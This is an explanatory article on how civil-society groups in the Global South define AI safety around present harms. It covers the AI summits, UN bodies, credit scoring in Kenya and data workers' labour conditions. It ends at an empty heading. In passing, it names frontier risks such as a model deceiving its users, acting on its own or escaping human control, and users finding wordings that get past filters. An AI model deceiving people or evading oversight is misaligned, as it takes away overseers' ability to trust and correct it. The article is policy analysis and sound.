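# How civil society in Africa, Latin America and South Asia defines AI safety around present harms

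## The groups, the summits and the meaning of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. People who use the term agree on little else, and they disagree most about which harms count. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. These institutes now look mainly for severe harm that the most capable models might cause. Many civil-society organisations in Africa, Latin America and South Asia want the term to cover present harms too, meaning the damage that AI systems, and the work of making them, already do to identifiable people. These organisations, which are outside government and business, include rights groups, worker associations and independent research institutes.

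The same chatbot can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. In London, staff at the AI Security Institute, which tests leading systems before companies release them, may want to know whether the chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. In Nairobi, a data worker (a person who labels, writes, checks or filters the material that goes into AI systems) may have spent months reading accounts of violence and abuse so that the chatbot would learn to refuse such content. This worker asks whether the company made the chatbot safely, which includes how the reading affected the people who had to do it and who pays for their treatment.

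### What "safety" meant at Bletchley

Much of the quarrel goes back to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's short introduction to the first such summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The document acknowledges that AI safety has no universally agreed definition and offers its own: "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological or economic, and they can affect one person or the whole world. The definition plainly covers someone who loses a pension to a faulty automated decision. It probably also covers the Nairobi worker, though one can argue over whether trauma from labelling is a harm "from AI" or from a badly run job.

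The agenda was much narrower than the definition. It focused on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and on two risks. These were misuse, such as a model helping an attacker with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people want to keep in line with human values and intentions. "Frontier risk" refers to severe harms like these, which come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The organisers left bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation to national governments and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. They wanted to avoid duplicating that work and had room for only about 100 participants, but said they did not mean to play down the other risks.

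The UK proposed a division of labour on AI safety, without arguing that present harms fall outside it. Southern groups complain about what happened to the present harms, which were left to be handled elsewhere. Research ICT Africa, in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, objects that global safety discussions often dwell on frontier risks and ignore the immediate harms common in its region. Some in Britain shared the objection. In July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models out of regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was right that the target moves, since the frontier does so by definition, and a system can keep doing damage long after it stops being advanced. Many of the systems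 that worry Southern groups, such as facial recognition cameras, were never frontier models.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has the same two layers. It describes fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection as critically important, and then sets out a programme of joint work on frontier risk. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, and the South was represented by countries including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

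The safety institute was probably the summit's most durable product. The UK opened the first on 2 November 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed social harms alongside dangerous capabilities among the risks it would explore. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Such institutes now test for national security risks such as cyber and biological threats. Singh and colleagues call this a broadening from earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech, but to anyone worried about bias it looks like a move away. It also keeps attention on what a model can do anywhere, while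 much of what Southern groups report arises only when a system is used in the context of particular institutions, languages and people.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi, and on to Geneva

Three more summits have followed. Singh and colleagues counted how often each declaration refers to AI safety. This is a crude measure, but the trend is clear.

| Summit | Who endorsed the final text | References to AI safety |
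|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

The Seoul summit kept Bletchley's approach and added specific agreements. Sixteen companies signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the ten countries in the table agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. None of these countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A wider group of 27 states agreed to work out when a model's capabilities would pose a "severe risk", according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, by the New Delhi think tank MP-IDSA. The hosts also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, which some people concerned about frontier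 risk saw as a dilution.

The emphasis changed openly at the Paris summit. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it with France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and argued that governance should encourage innovation and fair access to AI for the Global South as well as manage risk. The final statement centred on sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The US and the UK refused to sign it. The British government wanted more on national security and more clarity about global governance, while the American vice president complained of excessive regulation.

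New Delhi was the first summit in the series to take place in the Global South, and it was far larger than Bletchley, with about 600,000 people attending in person. India organised it around "people, planet and progress" and asked how countries could use AI in farming, health care, schools and public services. The non-binding declaration, which the US and the UK signed this time, uses the phrase "secure and trusted AI" and never mentions safety. The word "safe" did remain in the name of a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed a shared store of testing and evaluation resources for the Global South. Thirteen model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also promised to test their systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. That promise is closer to the concerns of Southern civil society than most of what the governments at Bletchley agreed.

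As the summit agenda moved away from frontier risk, it turned mostly to adoption rather than present harms, with more than $200 billion in investment announcements at New Delhi. Research ICT Africa, a South African institute, responded with its own safety agenda while governments were moving away from the word "safety". The institute wants accountability for harms such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release.

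The next summit will meet in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as one of the summit's two priorities, so the word "safe" may be returning, this time applied to how people use AI. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026).

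### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Host governments shape the summits. A separate track runs through the United Nations, where every member state has a seat whether or not it builds AI. The UN General Assembly set up the track's two parts in August 2025 in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise existing research into an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The panel presented its first report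 in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's findings in seven areas, from security to human rights and child safety. The panel found that the US holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which bears directly on who gets to set terms.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its chairs write a non-binding summary. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The second will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.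 The Assembly has yet to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue will continue after that.

Neither body may deal with military AI. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, observe that warfare and domestic surveillance were both largely missing from the Geneva discussions. The mandate explains the absence of warfare but not that of domestic surveillance. Surveillance by their own governments is among the main grievances of Southern rights groups.

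### Who the groups are

Roughly four kinds of organisation are involved in this dispute. One kind is the research institute, which gathers evidence and proposes policy. Two are South African: Research ICT Africa, in Cape Town, and the Global Center on AI Governance, which compiles an index comparing how countries handle responsible AI. Aneja and Gupta work at Digital Futures Lab, a research institute in India.

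Digital-rights groups began by defending privacy and free expression, and mostly came to AI through earlier disputes over data and surveillance. CIPESA, in Kampala, works on internet policy in Africa. Derechos Digitales started in Chile and works across Latin America, and Data Privacy Brasil focuses on data protection.

Worker associations, such as Kenya's Data Labelers Association, represent a narrower group of people, but they have a more direct claim to speak about the work they cover because their members do it.

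Coalitions take these concerns to international meetings. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for labour protections and for mechanisms that hold large technology corporations to account. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) focuses more on economic justice between North and South. Derechos Digitales hosts submissions from both coalitions on its website, and Data Privacy Brasil hosts the Alliance's priorities. The circle of organisations is fairly small, so two submissions are not necessarily two independent opinions.

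Some networks also include business. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the MAP-AI initiative it runs with a law-school centre in Delhi brings companies and civil society into the same discussions. The Global South Alliance, however, asked the UN to keep civil society distinct from other "non-state stakeholders", arguing that the various actors do not have equal power or access (*GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026*, 2026).

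### "Global South" as a label

The Global South usually means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The groups in this dispute work mainly in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, and not all of them like the term. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners and found that for many of them it suggests places that are all alike, behind, and ignorant of technology. Several used it anyway. One Ethiopian interviewee in Europe felt that others had imposed the term, but found that Western readers paid more attention to work that used it, and funders give people a similar reason to use it. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common such views are, but they help explain why some groups prefer "Majority World" or "Global Majority".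 Radiya-Dixit and Christin think those names hide the same differences, and advise writers to name the country or community they mean.

Another difficulty is political. A South African interviewee remarked that the Global South of the Chinese and South African governments was not the same as "our Global South". The UN consultations suggest a similar gap. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other types ranked safety first. These rankings are global and do not separate Southern governments from Northern ones, and respondents may have had different harms in mind when they ranked "safety", such as bioweapons or wrongful arrests. Still, the split fits the argument of Aneja and Gupta, who more bluntly criticise the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself, and fault governments that promote adoption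 despite its social costs or put the technology to harmful use.

Southern governments buy many of the surveillance and welfare systems that local groups oppose. Governments and local groups want some of the same things from abroad, and the Global South Alliance asks for financing and capacity-building much as a ministry would. But in the same document it also asks for people-centred, rights-based governance, which a government buying surveillance cameras has less reason to press for.

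## Safety as a property of how a system is used

Opening the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety carries over when AI technology moves between countries, once they align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Later that month, Liz Orembo (2026) objected in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo leads international engagement at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Southern groups use similar reasoning to support much of what they ask for.

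### Orembo's argument

Orembo separates model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do wherever people use it, such as deceiving its users, acting on its own, or helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Deployment risk arises from how a system interacts with particular institutions, languages and people. Her examples are discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, language failures and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. She thinks model risks deserve serious attention, but she criticizes international testing for concentrating on them and leaving deployment risks largely unmeasured.

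In a frontier test, evaluators might ask a model to plan a cyberattack and record how far it gets. The result is the same whether customers later use the model in London or Lagos, but the harm it does may differ. Orembo calls risk "relational" because that harm depends on what records local people leave behind, what a bank or ministry does with the model's output, and what happens when the output is wrong.

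Her last premise is that safety rules tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, jobs that generate records, reliable electricity, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Where all this exists, a company that has to publish a bad test result may face a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal, because the surrounding institutions, in her words, "convert disclosure into consequences". Where those institutions are weak, the company may publish the same result and face no consequences.

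If all this is right, a model can pass every frontier test and still be unsafe somewhere else, because the institutions and people around it are different there. This conclusion is weaker for harms that need a special capability, a limit Orembo does not spell out. A test can give some assurance about those harms everywhere, since a model that cannot help design a pathogen in London cannot do it in Lagos either. But we learn almost nothing from a pass about harms that need no special capability, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan.

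Few people who test frontier models would dispute the logic. The second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts advised on, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Engineers in older industries learned something similar from accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance to argue that safety depends on organisations and incentives as much as on components. The premise about institutions is harder to judge. Orembo asserts it without measuring it, and concedes that Northern institutions are imperfect too. Institutions must also vary a good deal within the South, where Kenya, for example, has had a data protection law since 2019.

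The two risks also overlap more than their names suggest. Orembo classes language failures as deployment risk, but a laboratory in California could find many of them by testing its model in the right language. No test of a model, however, would reveal that a welfare office offers no appeal. Some frontier risks also depend on local conditions. At *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, a 2025 webinar held by the US think tank Brookings, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that people who evaluate cyber risk need to know how criminals in Southeast Asia work, including those who run the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia. The distinction is probably most useful for identifying where a fault lies and who could fix it.

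### A loan refusal, step by step

Orembo's first example of a deployment risk is a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers. She mentions it only briefly, but *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes such systems in detail. Mwesigwa spent nine months in Nairobi among startups and banks that build them, and interviewed 30 people in and around the business. A hypothetical vegetable seller in the city wants to borrow money for stock. She has always repaid her neighbours, but she has no payslip. The lending practices described below come from the study.

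Her trouble begins with the training data, which lenders usually take from credit bureaus' records of past loans. A draft report for the World Bank and its private-sector arm found that bureau data cover only 40% of Kenya's small businesses. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025), a study built on synthetic data for Istanbul, explains that standard scorecards also reward things like the age of a mortgage, which people who deal mostly in cash do not have.

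Kenyan startups fill the gap with data from the borrower's phone. With her permission, at least formally, their apps read her text messages and reconstruct her mobile-money payments from the alerts. Data scientists then choose signals that might predict repayment. With no history of loans to learn from, they have to guess, which one consultant called "expert guesswork". One startup assumed at first that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay small loans, but only about 20% did.

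Some of the signals penalise habits that go with being poor. The same startup checks whether several people have applied for loans from one phone. This can be a sign of fraud, but it can also mean that a family shares a phone, as many do in rural areas and poorer parts of cities. Phone companies also reassign numbers that are no longer used, so our trader could get a SIM card whose number is linked to a stranger's default.

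Rather than refuse an applicant, many Kenyan lenders prefer to set a very low limit and raise it if she repays. An engineer recalled people who qualified for only 100 shillings, less than a dollar, which is no use to someone buying inventory. If she borrows and falls behind, the lender can report her to a credit bureau. By 2020 more than 2.6 million Kenyans had a negative listing, and about 15% of them owed less than two dollars.

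Three common checks might catch the fault: a capability test, which measures what the system can do; a bias audit, which compares how it treats different groups; and an appeal by the borrower.

| Step | What goes wrong | Capability test | Bias audit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records contain few informal workers | Misses it | Catches it if auditors compare the records with the population | Comes too late |
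| Choice of signals | A shared phone or reassigned number counts as risk | Misses it | Catches it if auditors know local habits | Can correct one borrower's file |
| Score | The model ranks informal workers badly | Measures accuracy only for people who got loans | Lacks repayment data for people whom the lender refused | Helps if the reviewer accepts other evidence |
| Decision | The lender refuses, or offers a useless amount | Misses it | Catches refusals, but may count a tiny loan as an approval | Helps if the borrower knows that something went wrong |

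A frontier capability test would be irrelevant here. One bank's data scientist described using a simple regression, and the startups usually limit their models to fewer than 20 signals. Such a model would easily pass because it cannot deceive anyone or design a weapon. Even if the lender replaced it with the most capable language model on the market, bioweapons tests would provide no information about the trader's loan.

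Lenders run their own performance test, the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. The bank's data scientist considered a Gini of 0.3 decent for new applicants. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.65, so the model ranks such a pair correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A product manager had seen default rates of between 15 and 30% even with scorecards that had a Gini of 0.8 or more.

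Lenders can run the test only on people who received loans, so they never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. If the model is too generous, the lender will see losses within weeks, but its accounts will not show whether the model is too strict with vegetable sellers. A bias audit has the same limitation unless the lender deliberately lends to some of the people it would normally refuse, which costs money. Auditors also need to know which applicants are informal workers, and the lender may never have recorded that.

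An appeal requires the borrower to challenge the decision herself. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, observes that we may have to rely on users to point out that a system has disadvantaged them. A borrower who is offered 100 shillings by an app may assume that this is the app's standard offer. Even if she complains and wins, the lender can correct her file without changing the model.

Not every refusal is a fault. Kenya's government launched a loan scheme, the Hustler Fund, in 2022, partly because existing scores excluded most people. According to an engineer at one of the telecom companies, its designers set aside signals such as gambling and account turnover, and the president announced that defaulters would not go on the bureaus' lists. The Kenya Human Rights Commission later put the default rate at 68.3%. Political promises probably explain some of the defaults, so the scheme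 is weak evidence, but it suggests that discarding such signals does not solve the problem.

Giving up on digital credit would also hurt people. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites research finding that access to loans from M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile loan product, made households about six percentage points less likely to go without essential spending after losing income. Wrongly refusing someone a loan therefore does harm, and one reason to call it a safety problem is that nobody involved in the lending process has much reason to notice it.

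### Three definitions

Orembo in effect treats safety as something a system can have in one place and lack in another, though she gives no one-sentence definition. Her account covers the vegetable seller and could also include bioweapons. But she describes deployment risk as beginning after a system leaves the laboratory, which leaves out the data worker in Nairobi, who was harmed before the chatbot's release.

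In the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, describe safety as "socio-technical", a matter of both technology and society. They focus on "significant threats" to the security of humanity and the environment, and sort Africa's risks into the three categories of the International AI Safety Report. Malicious use includes election deepfakes and police facial recognition, malfunction includes unreliable and biased systems, and systemic risk includes lost jobs, water use and electronic waste.

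Keeping the headings is shrewd because it presents African cases as part of a subject that frontier researchers already recognise. The 2026 edition of the international report retains all three, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But its scope is narrower, covering general-purpose systems and the risks linked to the most capable of them, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A lender's regression model falls outside that scope because it is neither general-purpose nor especially capable.

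The headings also fit the loan example badly. Segun and colleagues put biased loan rejections under malfunction, but the system that turns away the vegetable seller may be working as the lender intends, making money from people whose records it can read. Their section on systemic risk would suit her case better, but it covers only the environment and jobs lost to automation, so it again leaves out the data worker. Nobody has said how many refused loans make a "significant" threat.

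The white paper is stricter than Orembo about what to do with such systems. It discusses credit scoring together with predictive policing, and cites a warning that credit scores may entrench exclusion if they ignore informal economic practices. It advises against deploying such systems even when developers use local data, arguing that AI is inherently bad at predicting social outcomes. The M-Shwari findings are hard to reconcile with a general rule against AI credit scoring, though they measure the benefit of the loans and not the accuracy of the scores.

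The Brookings series on "Global Majority" perspectives, which included the webinar, contains several definitions of AI safety. Its introduction, *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), defines it broadly as work to make systems reliable, keep them in line with human values and stop them from causing serious harm. Two contributors gave rights-based definitions. Maia Levy Daniel, who covered Latin America, wrote that safety usually means requirements for AI systems, and obligations on the people responsible for them, that minimise harm and protect human rights. She added that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term. The usual word, *seguridad*, also means security. Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, tied safety to fundamental rights, ethical principles and the well-being of society.

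A definition based on rights sets out who owes what to whom, and it needs no minimum number of victims. The obligations Levy Daniel describes cover a system's whole life cycle, so they could also protect the data worker. It is less certain that they would protect the vegetable seller. She may have a right to an explanation or to freedom from discrimination, but nobody has a general right to a loan, and a definition based on rights can easily miss a harm that breaches no recognised right. The obligations are also often vague. Levy Daniel found most of the region's bills generic, with the exception of Brazil's, which has a detailed method for assessing a system's impact.

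Not all Southern contributors wanted a broad definition. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, defined the field as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could scale up, which would exclude the vegetable seller. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania, wanted safety to mean "controlling present damage" and called the existing movement a failure.

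### What safety researchers actually study

All these writers are reacting to a field they see as preoccupied with catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked that view against the research literature. They searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for the stages of a system's life. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They read the abstracts and then the full texts, and kept 383 papers.

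They sorted the papers into eight types by the risk each one addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning models that fail when their data are messy or unusual, followed by a lack of monitoring. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes the few papers on existential risk. They also mapped which terms appeared together and found four clusters: people and society, the safe training of agents that learn by trial and error, the reliability of classifiers, and deliberate attacks on models. They concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, and that the field should welcome people who are not worried about extinction.

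The review shows that published safety research is much broader than its reputation, but it helps Southern groups less than its title suggests. A search for "robust" returns a lot of ordinary engineering, some of it by people who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers too specific to one application to offer general lessons, so a study of how Kenyan lenders score informal workers would probably not have qualified. They acknowledge leaving out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review does not cover any effect the safety institutes have had on the field since.

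### Is the definition too broad?

If every social harm is a safety problem, the word "safety" no longer helps people set priorities. An engineer who hears that it covers refused loans, electronic waste, election deepfakes and bioweapons may reasonably ask what to work on first, and a regulator with 20 staff has the same problem.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition about as broad as any of the Southern ones. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. Including development brings data workers back in, and they mention harm to these workers as something an evaluation might examine. The definition excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power and work whose main aim is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. By that reasoning, an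 appeal that compensates the vegetable seller is a matter of justice, and it also becomes a matter of safety if it leads the lender to repair the model.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under a broad definition of safety, work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. Funders would judge each project by how much harm it was likely to prevent, and work on catastrophic risk would still come first if it was likely to prevent the most. They suspect that it would not. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but funders would then need a common scale to compare a million small wrongful refusals with a slight chance of an engineered pandemic, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not provide one.

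Perhaps a definition of safety should not have to set priorities among harms. The word "medicine" is still useful even though it covers both sprained ankles and epidemics, because doctors set priorities through triage and divide the work among specialists. Orembo's distinction offers at least the beginnings of a division of labour for AI. The developer is best placed to test what a model can do, the lender can find out whom it turns away, and a public authority can make sure that appeals work. They can all start without first ranking every harm.

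The other half of the objection is that these harms already have names. Researchers have studied bias and exclusion for years as "AI ethics", and lawyers treat them as human rights issues. Some people who make this point are on the side of those harmed. Human rights advocates writing in Just Security argue that existing human rights law is the most widely accepted and comprehensive tool, and that regulators don't need to start from scratch. They regard "AI safety", as people now use the term, as a distraction from AI's unequal effects. On this view, Southern groups would do better to enforce the rights they have than to fight over a term that came from others.

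The reply is that governments and funders use the word "safety" to decide which harms get institutes, money and tests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries affect whom policymakers treat as experts and which projects get priority. They want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness in AI safety, argues that the field's scope determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

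The effect extends to the forms that testers fill in. For *Going PLACES* (2026), people in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures. The form offered the usual categories, such as violence, hate speech, stereotyping and sexual content. Some of the failures fitted none of these, so testers chose "Other" and described the problem in their own words in a comment box. The comments let the researchers identify further harms that the results would otherwise have missed, including the erasure of local ways of life.

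The timing weakens this reply. Governments have been dropping the word "safety" from their institutes and declarations, so Southern groups may be winning a claim to a label that is losing its value. The renamed institutes still test frontier models before the public can use them, however, and older labels such as data protection have rarely secured checks that early. If a lender misuses the vegetable seller's data, for example, she can complain to Kenya's data protection commissioner only once the damage has begun.

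## Data work as a safety problem

Orembo's idea of deployment risk leaves out harm to the people who make a system. Data workers draw boxes around cars, transcribe speech, rate chatbot answers and take down violent posts, usually for companies that do not employ them. Whether their conditions are a matter of AI safety, ordinary labour rights or both depends largely on how the work reaches them and how much the finished system relies on it.

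### How an order reaches a worker

A company that wants a car to recognise pedestrians might need boxes drawn around every person in a million street photographs. Paying staff near its headquarters to draw them would be expensive. According to Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, companies send most large labelling jobs to the Global South, mainly by two routes. Platforms such as Remotasks and Appen offer the tasks online to people who work from home, while outsourcing firms such as Sama, in Kenya, and CloudFactory, in Nepal, hire people to do them in an office.

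Data workers can be paid very little per task. In an interview for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), Ephantus Kanyugi, vice president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, recalled a platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. At five seconds a task, a worker would finish 720 an hour and earn about 22 cents. At one task a second, without a pause, she would earn $1.08. This was a single offer, and many workers earn more. Aapti Institute cites hourly pay of $1.50 and $2 in parts of the South. It also reports that Kenyans who worked on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour, while contractors in the United States got about $15 for similar work.

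Software often sets the pace of work. In a second study, on management by software, Aapti Institute describes queues in which a worker must submit one task before starting the next. Programs may record her keystrokes, breaks and speed, and a webcam can check her identity. She may have to pass unpaid tests before she earns anything. Outsourcing firms add CCTV and supervisors. Moderators report having only seconds for each item, in queues that can reach thousands of items in a shift.

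Many workers must also get 98 or 99% of their answers right. Workers who miss their targets can lose bonuses that make up more than half of their pay, have to work unpaid overtime, or lose their jobs. In the Philippines, whole teams have lost days off because one member missed a target.

Data workers can also lose their income without being dismissed. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, and describes one family in detail. The 13-year-old son started first, labelling pictures of roads for a platform called Hive on an old school computer, and eventually earned 18 cents. The rest of the family joined him, and in December 2020 they made $20 in a single day. Early the next year, the rates fell sharply and their best-paid task disappeared. By the summer the family, whom Hive had never hired, could no longer earn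 the $5 a week it required before paying anything out.

Each link in the chain moves some liability away from the company that ordered the work. A technology company that buys labels from a contractor avoids an employer's duties over wages and dismissal. The contractor can then limit its own duties. In Kenya, according to Aapti Institute, outsourcing firms have timed contracts to expire before workers qualified for regular benefits. Platforms go further and treat workers as self-employed, which puts them outside minimum-wage and social security rules. Where there are several subcontractors, workers may not know who owes them wages or counselling, and non-disclosure agreements discourage them from talking about it.

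The client still keeps a good deal of control, since it can set the standards for the work, supply the software that tracks it and end the contract. Joan Kinyua, founding president of the Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute, a US research group, that workers formed the association because they had nowhere to take complaints, such as going unpaid for a month's work. The association now has about 1,100 members.

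### The work behind a safety filter

Developers usually use examples to teach a chatbot to recognise and refuse requests for descriptions of child abuse. People read thousands of passages and mark which ones describe abuse and how severe it is. The developer trains a filter on most of these labels and tests it on the rest. The filter can spare millions of users such material because a much smaller number of people read it first. Other workers compare pairs of the chatbot's answers and pick the less harmful one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. When users find a wording that gets past these protections, someone may have to read and label the results too.

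Data workers have little protection when the work stops. Roughly three dozen Sama employees worked for OpenAI until Sama dropped the contract in early 2022, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). Most moved to lower-paid work and the others lost their jobs.

Models can now do much of the labelling, which should reduce workers' exposure to disturbing material, but Aapti Institute argues that people still need to check synthetic data and other substitutes. If they mainly check cases that are difficult for models, there may be fewer workers, each seeing a higher proportion of disturbing or ambiguous material.

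Even someone who cares only about how models behave has a reason to look at working conditions. A worker with a few seconds for each item and a 98% accuracy target has more incentive to guess what the checker will say than to think carefully about an ambiguous passage. Participants in Aapti Institute's African consultation said that workers do not learn what the data are for, so they may not know which mistakes matter. Aviation authorities limit pilots' hours to protect passengers as well as pilots, and the same reasoning could apply to data work.

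The link between tired labellers and weak filters is still an inference. Researchers have mostly asked workers about their lives and have learned little about the filters those workers helped to build. Technology companies and their contractors could test the link fairly easily, since they already record how long each task takes and how often workers answer correctly.

### What workers report

The widest testimony comes from Equidem, a labour rights organisation that interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) describes post-traumatic stress, substance dependency, exploitative contracts and retaliation against union organisers. Before publication, Equidem received one reply from Meta, two from OpenAI and one from the data-labelling company Scale AI, and it lists all four with the report.

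The accounts come from 113 people in four countries, so the harm is hard to attribute to a single office. They cannot show how common the harm is, because people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Non-disclosure agreements could skew the sample in either direction, since the workers who suffered most may be the most willing to speak or the most afraid to. Aapti Institute's studies add three consultations and more than 35 expert interviews, but they are less independent of Equidem than they appear, because their figures on lost bonuses and team penalties come from Equidem.

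The Kenyan survey by the Data Labelers Association and WageIndicator, which compares pay across countries, is smaller but includes more figures. They collected 57 anonymous responses from volunteers in the weeks around Sama's mass layoffs. 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, adjusted for hours. Only two in ten men and none of the women reached the "Living Tariff", WageIndicator's estimate of what a self-employed data worker needs to cover living expenses and costs such as insurance, internet access and electricity.

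Men earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) in the month before the survey, and women about 21,850. These averages are not adjusted for hours worked. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. Women also did 20 hours of unpaid work on average, such as looking for tasks. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future.

About half the respondents were women, so one person's answer shifts the figure for either sex by three or four percentage points. Worry about the future is unsurprising during mass redundancies. The pay result is more useful because it shows that most of these workers earned at least the minimum wage. A labour inspector who checked only for illegal wages would find little wrong.

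The evidence on content moderators' mental health is thin for such serious claims. A good study would compare moderators with similar people in other jobs, ideally starting before the moderators took the job. The Global Center on AI Governance cites a finding from the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project, that African content moderators have more psychological distress and lower well-being than moderators elsewhere. Moderators everywhere see disturbing material, so the difference suggests that something else about the African workers' situation also matters. It could be pay, insecurity, poor counselling or a worse mix of content, and this comparison cannot show which.

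### The Kenyan lawsuits and Meta's exit

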